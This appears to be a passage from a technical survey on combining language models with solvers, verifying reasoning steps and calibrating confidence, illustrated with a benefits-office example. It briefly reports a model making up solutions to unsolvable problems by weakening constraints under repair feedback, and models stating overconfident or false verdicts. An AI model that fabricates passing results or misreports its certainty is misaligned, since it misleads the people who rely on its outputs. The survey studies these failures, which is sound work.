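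The difference matters when a system asks the model to revise its program. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) studied answer set programming, a language for stating rules and constraints, and found that revision raised average performance from 54.6% to 78.0%. But some runs never produced an approved program because the program remained unsatisfiable, failed to compile or timed out, and some approved programs were wrong.

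Sarkar tested how models handle unsolvable problems, using a benchmark in which 14 of the 77 problems have no solution. The model gets up to three attempts at repair. When DeepSeek-v3.2 was told only that its program had no solution, it made up solutions to 11 of the 14. When it was also given the minimal core, it made up one. It had made up none without a solver, so the repair loop caused the false answers. A second model, gemma4:31b, made up no solutions with either kind of feedback.

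One of the unsolvable problems is to colour four mutually adjacent nodes with three colours so that no neighbours match. When the solver reported only that there was no solution, DeepSeek weakened its colouring constraint and gave two neighbours the same colour. When it saw the unsatisfiable core, it kept the constraint unchanged and reported that there was no solution.

This evidence doesn't isolate the value of the core. The core in this example contained a single general colouring constraint, so it located very little. The accompanying message also included an instruction, missing from the bare verdict, to leave the program unchanged if the problem itself was unsolvable. That permission may explain much of the improvement. In another case Sarkar describes, a duty roster for six workers, the location does seem to have helped. The core listed seven constraints, and the model identified its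 staffing requirement for the last day as too strict.

### Choosing which input to give up

Logic can't decide which item on the pension form is wrong, because removing any of the three restores consistency. Confidence scores can help. Suppose the vision module assigns 0.62 to the birth year and 0.99 to the pension, and the translated rule has a confidence of 0.90. Each confidence p becomes a log-odds weight:

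w = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the errors are independent, the correction set with the lowest total weight is the most probable set of errors. The weights are 0.49 for the birth year, 4.60 for the pension and 2.20 for the rule, so the birth year would be the most probable error.

The same confidences give the probability that each item is the culprit, on the assumption that exactly one is wrong:

| Only this item is wrong | Calculation | Result | Share of total |
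|---|---|---|---|
| Born 2010 | 0.38 × 0.99 × 0.90 | 0.339 | 0.83 |
| Receives a pension | 0.62 × 0.01 × 0.90 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Pensioners are at least 60 | 0.62 × 0.99 × 0.10 | 0.061 | 0.15 |

A clerk should check the birth year first. If several items can be wrong at once, the probability that the birth year is wrong rises slightly, to 0.85, and the probability that the rule is wrong rises to 0.22.

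The ranking depends on confidences from two components. If the language model is overconfident and the rule's true chance of being right is only 0.60, the rule's weight falls to 0.41, and dropping it then loses less weight than dropping any other item. The rule could well be wrong, since a 16-year-old may receive an orphan's pension.

Repeated conflicts are evidence against the rule. If four forms with the same confidences conflict with it, giving up the four birth years carries a total penalty of 1.96, still less than the 2.20 for giving up the rule. With a fifth form, the penalty for the birth years rises to 2.45, and the rule is more likely to be wrong. An office that resolves each form separately would correct five birth years and never question the rule. The calculation assumes independent misreadings, so a smudge on the scanner that spoils the same digit on every form would wrongly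 count as repeated evidence against the rule.

### Properties that pass without a real test

Engineers also use solvers to prove general properties, such as "nobody with an income of 15,000 euros or more gets the discount". The narrow reading of the rule violates this property because it gives the discount to students with high incomes, and a solver should find such a student. But if the language model has also written an assumption that all incomes are below 15,000 euros, the solver finds no violation, because the assumption excludes everyone the property applies to.

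A property can pass without properly testing the design, which verification engineers call a vacuous pass. *Towards Reliable LLM-Assisted Verification Artifact Generation in EDA* (Qayyum, Ul Ain and colleagues) lists three causes in properties that language models write for chip designs. The event that triggers the property may be impossible in the design, the assumptions may exclude the behaviour of interest, or part of the property may have no effect on the result.

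A checker detects an impossible trigger by having the solver search for a case that meets it. Here, the solver would search for an applicant with an income of at least 15,000 euros, and a result of "unsatisfiable" would mean the trigger is impossible. Repeating the search without the assumptions shows whether they make it impossible. To test whether part of a property has any effect, the checker deletes or changes that part and runs the proof again. If the property "people over 65 with low income and a valid card get the discount" still passes without "and a valid card", the formal rule doesn't require a card. This is a serious omission if the office requires one.

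Qayyum and colleagues propose running such checks on every generated property that passes. When a property fails, their framework uses the counterexample to assess whether the property or the chip is more likely to be defective. They applied the framework to two modules of OpenTitan, an open chip design, and found that the quality of the properties differed substantially between the modules.

### A language model inside the proof procedure

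In the systems described so far, the solver receives all its facts before it starts. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) instead has the proof procedure query a language model about individual statements as they come up. The procedure is a tableau, which breaks formulas into simpler parts and follows each possible case until it either ends in a contradiction or remains open.

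For each basic statement, the system asks the model separately whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. The pair of answers gives four main results:

| Can verify | Can refute | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Contradiction, or "glut" |
| No | No | Ignorance, or "gap" |

Suppose the discount office needs to know whether someone on an evening course counts as a student. A single yes-or-no question would force the model to guess. A glut suggests that there are arguments both ways and the office should settle the definition, while a gap suggests that the model needs to know more about the course.

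The system asks each question several times, takes the majority answer and stores it, so that a statement keeps the same value throughout a proof. It also uses a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction about one statement doesn't imply every other statement. Allen and colleagues prove that adding the language model leaves the tableau sound and complete. This holds because the logic's rules are valid for every possible assignment of truth values, and the model's stored answers are one such assignment. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the answers are true.

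Six models from 2024 and 2025 judged whether proposed answers to questions were correct, using 400 question-answer pairs from each of two collections, GPQA and SimpleQA. The table compares macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false answers, for a single judgement and for the paired questions. The paired method abstained on gluts and gaps, so its score covers only the remaining cases.

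| Data and models | F1, single judgement | F1, paired questions | Share judged by paired method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 58.9% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50.4% |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58.4% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 49.9% |

These gains are modest given that the method abstains on 41% to 50% of the cases. The comparison is also uneven, because the single judgement covered the difficult cases too. It would be fairer to compare against a single confidence score, with the threshold set to abstain equally often. The paired questions used about twice as many tokens and took 2.6 to 3 times as long.

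Whether a statement counts as a contradiction or a gap depends heavily on the model. In one SimpleQA test, GPT models produced contradictions for 59.0% of the statements, both verifying and refuting them, and left almost no gaps. Claude models produced contradictions for 19.6% and left gaps for 30.4%. An office that switched models would therefore get different warnings about the same claims.

Allen and colleagues also built a set of 228 statements about medicines, including some deliberately false rules, such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive". The system derived 712 further statements, and GPT-4o's answers conflicted with the rules' conclusions in 92 places, including the claim that each of 25 opioids was non-addictive. There were also two gaps, where the model could neither verify nor refute a statement. The same happened in a smaller example in the paper, about whether aspirin is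 safe for the heart.

The method can detect a rule that is consistent but false if the language model has information that contradicts it. It is less suited to private facts. A language model has information about whether Valium can be addictive but none about a particular applicant's income, so it should return a gap for the income. If it wrongly verifies a statement, the proof continues with the incorrect value. Allen and colleagues leave a full measurement of such errors to future work.

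### Separating extraction errors from reasoning errors

Tran (2026), in *Temporal Reasoning Is Not the Bottleneck*, uses inconsistency to distinguish misread text from faulty inference in questions about time. A language model extracts events from a text and arranges them in a graph, with constraints such as "the meeting ended before the journey began". A symbolic program then derives the answer. For each step, the system computes

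inconsistency = β × (model's uncertainty) + (1 − β) × max(0, ε − (U − L))

L and U are the lowest and highest support that the evidence gives the step, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A small network estimates the model's uncertainty from the model's internal state. If the total exceeds a threshold, the system retrieves more text or changes the event graph.

The second term is meant to detect contradictions, but it responds to any interval narrower than ε. Taken literally, the formula gives the same penalty to a step that the evidence fully supports, with L and U both equal to 1, as to a step that the evidence fully refutes, with both equal to 0.

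The experiments vary how much of the event structure the system receives. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | Synthetic, structure given | TempReason, structure given | TimeX-NLI, partly given | TRACIE, plain stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 56.3 | 46.8 | 55.0 | 50.1 |
| Symbolic program alone | 100 | 100 | 63.2 | 50.0 |
| Both, without the signal | 100 | 100 | 68.4 | 50.3 |
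| Both, with the signal | 100 | 100 | 75.1 | 50.2 |

When given the structure, both the full system and the symbolic program alone answered all 4,000 questions correctly. This shows that the program applies its rules correctly and that the later errors come from extraction. It doesn't support the broader claim in Tran's title, since the language model alone got about half of these questions wrong. On TimeX-NLI, the signal improved the score by 6.7 percentage points. The main results show that the signal helps with repair, but they are only indirect evidence that it locates errors, because they don't report how often it pointed to the faulty step.

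On TRACIE, the signal failed, staying low throughout even though the system made 249 errors. All of them were false negatives, and the accuracy implies about 500 questions, so the system could have got this result by answering "no" almost every time. The signal stayed low because the language model had failed to extract events that the stories only implied, and events missing from the graph can't cause contradictions.

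### False inputs that fit together

A solver cannot detect false inputs that are consistent with one another, such as a birth year of 1980 misread as 1950 on the pension form. The repair loop in Sarkar's system also fails to catch a missing constraint if the program is still solvable without it. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) therefore describes solver feedback on meaning as rigorous but partial.

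*Know Your Limits* (2026), which gives an idea of how common such errors are, had five models translate legal questions into code for an SMT solver. A program counted as invalid if it was missing or unusable after three repair attempts, or if its premises contradicted one another.

| Model | Wrong classifications | Invalid programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 25.5% | 0% |
| GPT | 39.7% | 6.1% |
| Qwen | 51.7% | 15.6% |
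| DeepSeek | 54.7% | 23.6% |
| Llama | 63.2% | 28.7% |

Claude's programs all ran and had consistent premises, but a quarter of its classifications were wrong. At least 31% of the other models' classifications were wrong without a failed run or inconsistent premises to signal the error, even if every invalid program is counted as a wrong classification. A model that writes cleaner code may therefore make fewer errors overall while a larger share of them goes unnoticed.

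Some falsehoods can't cause a conflict because the formal language can't express them. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework assignment late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may return VALID. AWS says this verdict covers only the parts of the input that the policy's variables capture.

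With overlapping fields, such as an age and a birth year, a solver misses fewer input errors. But each additional rule can be wrong, and a false rule about pensions would cause the solver to flag accurate forms.

### Solver bugs and checked proofs

A solver bug can make the verdict wrong, as with the four soundness bugs that the Once4All tests found. A false "satisfiable" is easy to catch, because a short program can substitute the returned values into the constraints and test whether they hold. An "unsatisfiable" verdict comes with no values to test, so many solvers can output a proof for a separate program to check.

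For the 22-year-old student under the narrow reading, the proof that he gets the discount assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. He is a student. (form)
2. He is not a student, or he gets the discount. (rule)
3. He doesn't get the discount. (assumption)
4. He gets the discount. (from 1 and 2)
5. Contradiction. (from 3 and 4)

The checker only has to handle a few kinds of step, so it can be far smaller and simpler than the solver, which uses elaborate methods to search quickly. If a bug in the search produces an invalid step, the checker rejects the proof. Researchers have also used proof assistants to verify some of the checkers. The inputs that the proof uses, here the form entry, the rule and the assumption, make up an unsatisfiable core. The check confirms that these inputs conflict, but not that the core is minimal.

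Proof checking is most mature for propositional formulas and less complete for solvers that also handle arithmetic or text. When no checkable proof is available, an engineer can run the same formula through a second solver, although both solvers can make the same mistake. Dantas and colleagues report that ESBMC supports six interchangeable solvers, which makes such comparisons practical.

Even a checked proof covers only the formula the solver received. Hybrid systems often use another program to convert readable constraints into the solver's input format. If that program turns "income below 15,000" into "income at most 15,000", the checker will accept a valid proof that someone earning exactly 15,000 euros has a low income.

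## Finding the unreliable step in a language model's reasoning

Language models usually write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they give an answer or a formula. A solver can't check most of these steps, because they are in ordinary language. Suppose the discount office's model handles the claim from the student with 30,000 euros like this:

1. The applicant is a student with an income of 30,000 euros.
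2. In the rule, "with low income" describes only the people over 65.
3. So a student's income doesn't matter.
4. So the applicant gets the discount.

The office means the broad reading of the rule, so step 2 is wrong. Steps 3 and 4 are wrong only because they follow from step 2.

### One score for several steps

If each step in a four-step trace is right with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent, the whole trace is right with probability 0.81. A trace with three certain steps and one step at 0.81 has the same overall probability, so a reader who sees only that number can't tell whether to check every step or just one. In a real trace, errors are not independent, because a model can make an early mistake and then base later steps on it with high confidence.

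For this reason, most research looks for the first wrong step. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) defines the task formally. A verifier reads the trace one step at a time, answers yes or no to whether each step is correct, and reports the first "no" as the location of the error. The reported location is too late if the verifier accepted a faulty step, and too early if it rejected a sound one.

The first step that looks wrong may also come after the mistake. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) distinguishes the step that introduces an error from the step that exposes it. Step 2 of the student's trace is a plausible reading of the sentence, so a verifier might accept it and reject step 3, where the odd consequence appears. If the clerk corrected only step 3, the misreading in step 2 would remain.

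### Token probability and entropy

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so finding the probability of the chosen token and the entropy over the alternatives takes almost no extra computation. Both measures reflect uncertainty about the wording as well as the inference, as the earlier example of "At" and "left" showed.

Some methods try to remove this noise. Claim conditioned probability (CCP) discounts alternatives with the same meaning, and TokenSAR gives more weight to tokens that contribute more to the meaning of a sentence. They find the first wrong step somewhat more often than raw probabilities do, but a different kind of signal gives the best results in the comparison below.

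### Small changes to the embeddings

Wen and colleagues look for tokens whose probability depends delicately on the text before them. A model represents each input token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The method changes these numbers very slightly and records which tokens of the existing response become more or less probable:

1. The model answers the question as usual, and the text of its response then stays fixed.
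2. A program adds random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001, to the embeddings of every token in the question and the response.
3. The model processes the altered sequence once. This single pass gives a new probability for every token in the response, because each prediction depends only on the tokens before it.
4. The program repeats this 20 times and computes each token's score, the variance of its log-probability:

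 Pert(x_t) = Var[log Pr(x_t | H + ε)]

 where H stands for the embeddings before token x_t and ε for the noise.
5. Each sentence counts as one step and gets the highest score among its tokens. The program flags the 10% or 20% of steps with the highest scores.

In the example of the players who swap positions, noise lowered the probability of "At" only from 0.252 to 0.248. It lowered the probability of the mistaken "left" from 0.773 to 0.696 and raised that of the correct "right" from 0.222 to 0.295.

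For small noise, the score is approximately the noise variance times the squared length of the gradient of log Pr(x_t), which measures how strongly the embeddings influence the token. If only two tokens are possible and the chosen one has probability p, this becomes

Pert ≈ (noise variance) × (1 − p)² × ‖g‖²

where g measures how strongly the earlier text influences the choice between the two. "At" gets a low score because the earlier text hardly affects the choice between "At" and "After", so g is small. The formula also explains a weakness. For a mistake with p = 0.99, the factor (1 − p)² is 0.0001, compared with about 0.05 for "left", so the method will usually miss errors that the model makes with confidence. Wen and colleagues show such a case. From the statement that a tractor was the second oldest vehicle, a model inferred that it was the second newest, and several harmless words got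 higher scores than the mistake.

A second version of the method replaces the random noise with a single small shift to every embedding, in the direction that makes the whole response less probable. It scores each token by how much its log-probability falls. This adversarial version took 0.28 seconds per response with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.90 seconds for the random version and 12.79 seconds for generating the response.

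Wen and colleagues tested both versions on mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and logic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The responses came from three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong step in each, and a human inspector agreed with 93.9% of the 180 labels they checked. The table shows how often the flagged steps included the first wrong one, as a range in per cent over the three models:

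| Signal | Maths, top 10% | Maths, top 20% | Logic, top 10% | Logic, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least probable token | 16–21 | 28–38 | 15–27 | 32–50 |
| Mean token probability | 10–16 | 19–32 | 10–20 | 26–39 |
| Highest token entropy | 14–23 | 24–41 | 13–25 | 30–50 |
| Mean token entropy | 10–15 | 19–35 | 12–19 | 27–41 |
| CCP | 20–31 | 34–50 | 20–30 | 40–54 |
| TokenSAR | 19–26 | 29–42 | 22–30 | 41–54 |
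| Graph uncertainty | 15–21 | 21–32 | 16–31 | 30–44 |
| TokUR, highest token | 26–28 | 44–48 | 25–29 | 42–47 |
| TokUR, mean | 19–23 | 35–42 | 22–24 | 39–42 |
| Random perturbation | 31–40 | 50–54 | 28–38 | 46–55 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 34–45 | 50–59 | 35–42 | 50–58 |

TokUR perturbs the model's weights instead of the embeddings. Graph uncertainty samples several responses and checks which sentences recur, but it often flags the steps after the mistake as well, so it is poor at finding where the mistake began. With 300 responses per model and task, each figure has a margin of error of up to about six percentage points, so the adversarial version's lead is clear at 10% but smaller and less certain at 20%. The program always flags at least one step, so in a five-sentence response the "top 10%" is a fifth of the sentences.

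On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the adversarial version ranked the first wrong step in its top 10% for 32% of responses from gpt-oss-20b and 36% from Qwen3.5-27B. CCP, the best existing alternative, did so for 23% and 30%. Each model had only 100 responses, so the lead with Qwen3.5 could be due to chance. At detecting false facts in celebrity biographies, the perturbation methods were much worse than graph uncertainty, which had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.89. A model that has learned a wrong birth date doesn't derive it from the earlier text, so small changes to that text may not affect the date it gives.

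A correct step can also be uncertain. Wen and colleagues took responses in which every step was right, to questions that often got different answers on repeated attempts. They regenerated individual steps ten times from the same preceding text. Among the top 10% of steps by adversarial score, the riskiest one came out wrong in 19% to 31% of the new attempts, on average. Among the steps with the least probable tokens, the figure was 10% to 22%.

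### Revising the flagged steps

To test whether the flags are useful, Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question. If no more than 70% of the answers agreed, they took one response with the most common answer and gave its flagged steps to GPT-5.6. For each step that introduced a new error, GPT-5.6 explained the problem and suggested a correction, and the original model then revised its response. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of 100 mathematics questions:

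| Questions and model | Most common answer | Least probable token, 10% | Adversarial, 10% | Least probable token, 20% | Adversarial, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precalculus, Llama | 43 | 43 | 51 | 54 | 54 |
| Precalculus, Qwen | 69 | 71 | 78 | 74 | 79 |
| Counting and probability, Llama | 57 | 60 | 70 | 66 | 77 |
| Counting and probability, Qwen | 82 | 85 | 88 | 87 | 89 |

Revision raised accuracy, and at 10% it worked better with the adversarial flags than with the least probable tokens. But GPT-5.6 is far stronger than the models it was advising, so part of the gain comes from its help rather than from the flags. The comparison didn't test GPT-5.6 on randomly chosen steps, which would have separated the two effects. On a set of logic questions, the most common answer was already right more than 90% of the time, so revision could add little.

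### Models that grade each step

A process reward model is a separate model trained on labelled examples to estimate whether each step of a reasoning trace is correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists ProcessBench and PRMBench among the benchmarks for finding faulty steps in mathematics. The survey treats judging final answers and finding wrong steps as different abilities, so a good score on one doesn't show that a model is good at the other.

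In ProcessBench, experts marked the earliest error in each solution. According to *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026), results on the benchmark showed that several process reward models generalise poorly to harder problems. The paper also mentions ThinkPRM, a grader that writes out its check of each step and needs far fewer labelled steps for training.

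*MedPRMBench* (2026) evaluates a grader that looks for the first wrong step in medical reasoning. The grader identified that step exactly in 89.0% of 6,500 reasoning traces with errors, and it raised a false alarm on only 2.0% of 6,500 clean traces. The errors were planted deliberately, and they may be easier to find than errors a model makes by itself. The grader was less useful for choosing among 64 complete solutions to an exam question. Its step scores alone did not rank the solutions reliably, and they helped only when combined with the number of solutions that agreed on an answer.

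An ordinary language model can also grade steps with suitable instructions. *PRISM* (2026) has a model mark each step +1 if it is correct and useful, 0 if it is correct but trivial, and −1 if it is wrong or depends on a wrong step. Ideally, steps 2, 3 and 4 of the student's trace would therefore each get −1, and the clerk should begin with step 2. But the grader can mark step 2 correctly only if someone has told it which reading the office intends.

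Wen and colleagues point out that many open-ended reasoning tasks have no suitable grader, and cite Hard2Verify, a 2026 benchmark for checking individual steps in open-ended frontier mathematics. An office with its own regulations would have to label steps itself or rely on a grader trained on other material.

### Confidence that a model states

Asking a model for its confidence requires no access to its internal workings. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (2023) found that models almost always rated their confidence above 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. Standard training for reasoning encourages such overconfidence, because it gives a reward of 1 for any correct final answer, even a lucky guess, and 0 for a wrong one.

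Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward. Their method, RLCR, has the model reason about its uncertainty and state a confidence q along with its answer. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. A logarithmic penalty, another common choice, would lack this property. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 would earn 0.

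Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
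| Standard training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Standard training with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, but its expected calibration error (ECE) on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. In a similar experiment on mathematics, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate confidence model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR.

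Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the model with standard training to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without writing an analysis. Its confidence is a single number for the whole answer. The written analysis may mention a doubtful step, but the experiments evaluate only the number, so they don't show whether the analysis identifies the right step.

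A model could instead describe all the answers it considers possible, which would give a clerk more information than a percentage. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, a study from Apple, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether such descriptions match the answers a model gives when asked repeatedly. They took a new answer from the model, hid one word, and had a second model predict that word twice, once using the description and once using 50 sampled answers. The more similar the two predictions, the better the description represents the samples.

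By this measure, most models could not describe their own range of answers. For 13 of 16 models, reasoning about the possibilities and summarising them gave a worse description than stating one answer. For 36% of questions, Qwen2.5 72B described several answers although its samples contained only one. Four models trained specifically for reasoning did no better. But when Kirchhof and colleagues showed each of the 16 models 20 of its own sampled answers and asked for a summary, the summary was better than the single answer for 15 models and equally good for the other.

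For the discount rule, this is a reason to sample several translations rather than ask the model whether another reading exists. But a summary would still omit any reading the model never produces.

### Checking claims with a solver

A solver can check a reasoning step without relying on a confidence estimate if a program can translate the step into a formal language. *SymboUQ* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about where things are. The language model writes up to six short reasoning steps and a conclusion. A parser turns each claim it recognises into a subject, a relation and an object, such as (A, above, B). Directions become conditions on coordinates, so "A is above B" requires A to have the same horizontal position as B and a vertical position at least 1 higher. An algorithm then determines whether any layout satisfies all the conditions. Separate rules handle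 relations such as "inside" and "near".

The system trusts the description of the scene and adds the model's claims one at a time. A claim is entailed if it follows from the scene and the earlier claims, and contradicted if adding it leaves no possible layout. It is unknown if the solver can establish neither, and not evaluable if the earlier claims already contradict one another. For the scene "A is above B. B is right of C. D is near E", Yu and colleagues give this example:

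| Claim | Translated | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. B is right of C | Yes | Entailed |
| 2. A is upper right of C | Yes | Entailed |
| 3. D is near C | Yes | Unknown |
| 4. The arrangement is now clear | No | Unknown |
| 5. A is upper left of C | Yes | Contradicted |
| 6. Conclusion: A is upper left of C | Yes | Not evaluable |

Claim 3 is easy to translate, but the scene doesn't determine whether it is true. The system therefore uses two separate measures. Symbolizability, π, is the share of claims that the parser can translate, here 5/6. Determinacy, d, is the share of translated claims that the solver finds entailed or contradicted, here 3/5. Their product, δ = 1/2, is the share of all claims that the solver can settle. If claims 5 and 6 read "upper right", π would still be 5/6, but δ would rise to 2/3.

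SymboUQ uses these shares to weight different kinds of evidence about the final answer. It starts with eleven scores, some based on the solver's verdicts, some on the language model's internal states and some on token probabilities. Using 300 labelled answers from each dataset, it discards scores that rank no better than chance and reverses those that rank backwards. In its fullest form, it combines the remaining scores sⱼ as

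probability correct = logistic(b + Σⱼ (wⱼ + uⱼπ + vⱼδ) sⱼ)

where the logistic function converts any number into a probability. The labelled answers determine b and the weights w, u and v. A solver-based score can thus count for more when the solver has settled much of the trace. Nothing forces its weight to zero when the solver has settled nothing, so this depends on what the system learns from the labels.

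Yu and colleagues tested the method on five datasets of spatial questions with four models. Each cell gives SymboUQ's AUROC, followed in brackets by that of the best other method:

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGame | 0.844 (0.790) | 0.852 (0.865) | 0.945 (0.944) | 0.887 (0.884) |
| SpaRTQA | 0.657 (0.568) | 0.744 (0.656) | 0.709 (0.605) | 0.518 (0.529) |
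| SpaRTUN | 0.678 (0.558) | 0.655 (0.604) | 0.661 (0.590) | 0.595 (0.585) |
| SpaceNLI | 0.792 (0.724) | 0.771 (0.733) | 0.716 (0.624) | 0.756 (0.745) |
| SpaRP | 0.741 (0.701) | 0.631 (0.588) | 0.907 (0.704) | 0.636 (0.629) |

SymboUQ did best in 18 of the 20 cases, but its lead with Qwen3 was at most about 0.01. Some of its advantage comes from combining several scores. With Mistral on SpaRTQA, a combination without π and δ reached an AUROC of 0.617. Adding π and δ improved the AUROC in all 20 cases, by 0.026 to 0.052, and the improvement was statistically significant in 19.

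The solver helped most where it could settle many claims. On StepGame, the parser translated 78% of the claims and the solver settled 83% of those. On SpaRTQA, the parser translated 71%, but the solver settled only 41% of those. The solver-based scores alone were no better than chance on SpaRTQA.

SymboUQ predicts whether the final answer is right. Its solver also marks the first contradiction, but Yu and colleagues don't test how often this is the first wrong step. In their tests of individual claims, 81% to 87% of those the solver judged entailed were correct, but only 64% to 74% of those it judged contradicted were wrong. The contradiction verdicts are less reliable partly because the solver provisionally accepts the model's earlier claims. If the model wrongly writes "D is left of A" and later correctly writes that D is right of A, the solver flags the correct claim. About 13% of the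 contradictions depended on an unverified earlier claim, compared with 2.4% of the entailments.

Proof assistants such as Lean offer the same kind of check for mathematics. If a model writes its argument in Lean, Lean rejects any step it can't verify, though the fault may lie in an earlier statement that the model formalised wrongly. In the student's trace, a solver could confirm that steps 3 and 4 follow from step 2, but not that step 2 is correct, because step 2 is a claim about what a sentence means.

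### What each method requires

The choice of method depends partly on what a system's operator has access to:

| Method | Access to the model | Labels | Extra samples | Formal language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Token probabilities | None | None | No |
| Embedding perturbation | Embeddings, and gradients for the adversarial version | None | None, but extra passes through the model | No |
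| Process reward model | Text only | Correctness of many steps | None | No |
| RLCR | Ability to train the model | Correct final answers | None | No |
| Summary of sampled answers | Text only | None | 10 to 20 | No |
| SymboUQ | Internal states and token probabilities | Correctness of steps in one dataset, and 300 final answers for each new one | None | Yes |

An office that uses a closed commercial model can't perturb its embeddings or retrain it, so it can only use sampling, an external grader or a solver. With an open model, using token probabilities to choose which lines a clerk should read first takes the least computation, but perturbation adds little more and found the first wrong step more often. However, perturbation scores are not probabilities and only rank the steps within one response, so the office can't compare them directly with the vision module's confidence in a digit.

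## Combining uncertainty across components and tracing failures back

Uncertainty measured in one component can affect the decision only if it reaches the component that acts on it. On the woman's form, the vision module assigns 0.7 to the age 67 and 0.3 to 61. If the solver's input has room for only one age, the program connecting the two passes on 67. The solver then derives a grant, and its proof doesn't record the 30% chance that she doesn't qualify.

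The program could instead run the solver once for each possible age and weight each decision by the probability of that age, which gives a 0.7 probability of a grant. One doubtful field takes two solver calls, but ten fields with two possible readings each take 1,024. A system with many doubtful fields therefore needs a more compact method, such as the circuits in DeepProbLog.

### What a score is about

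A score that survives the handover can still mislead if the next component mistakes its meaning. Xia and colleagues describe each score by what it is about, whose uncertainty it expresses, who uses it and for what decision. For the discount office, such a description might look like this:

| Signal | What it is about | Who uses it | For what decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 67 has probability 0.7 | One field on one form | The program that calls the solver | Whether to try 61 as well |
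| Three of five translations agree | The formula, and so every claim | The person who maintains the rules | Whether to ask what the rule means |
| The income field is blank | Missing information | A clerk | Whether to write to the applicant |
| Clerks overturned 4% of decisions | The whole system | The office's auditor | Whether to keep using it |

Without this information, a score can be attached to the wrong thing, which Xia and colleagues call object drift. Suppose the vision module reads every field on the form of the student with 30,000 euros at 0.99 confidence, and the system stores this as "confidence: 0.99". A later program might treat the number as confidence in the decision and pay out automatically, although the score has nothing to do with the formula.

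Another failure, role mismatch, occurs when a score good enough for one use is applied to a more demanding one. For example, a clerk can use an embedding-perturbation score to decide which line of a reasoning trace to read first, but the score can't serve as a limit for automatic payments because it only ranks the lines within one response.

What a confidence score refers to can also change for good reason. In an example from Xia and colleagues, an employee asks a policy assistant whether a contractor can have an exception for buying a laptop. The assistant finds passages about employees but little about contractors. At first, the model's confidence score refers to its draft answer, and the system uses it to decide whether to involve a person. That person then sees a warning about the missing policy text, which is more useful than a low score for the draft. If many such cases accumulate,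 management may receive a report that questions about contractors often need human review.

Detailed uncertainty estimates are harder to pass between components than simple ones. Almost any program can store a single number, but a list of possible ages with probabilities is useful only if the receiving program can process it. More detailed estimates from the vision module therefore don't help until the interface can carry them.

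### The entropy of a system that calls a tool

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, combine a language model's uncertainty with that of a tool it calls. The model receives a request x and writes a tool call a. The tool returns a result z, and the model uses the request and the result to write the answer y. The probability of one complete run is

p(y, z, a | x) = p(a | x) × p(z | a) × p(y | z, x)

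This formula contains an assumption: given the request and the tool's result, the call has no further influence on the answer. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy also assume that the tool's entropy, H(z | a), is known and that they have access to the language model's probabilities. The entropy of the answer then follows in three steps:

1. The entropies of successive choices add up, so the entropy of the whole run is H(a | x) + H(z | a) + H(y | z, x).
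2. The same total can start with the answer, which gives H(y | x) + H(a | x, y) + H(z | a, x, y).
3. The two sums are equal, so

 H(y | x) = H(a | x) + H(z | a) + H(y | z, x) − H(a | x, y) − H(z | a, x, y)

The two subtracted terms measure how much doubt about the call and the result remains once the answer is known. This doubt didn't affect the answer. For example, if the vision module is uncertain between 67 and 69, the woman gets the discount either way.

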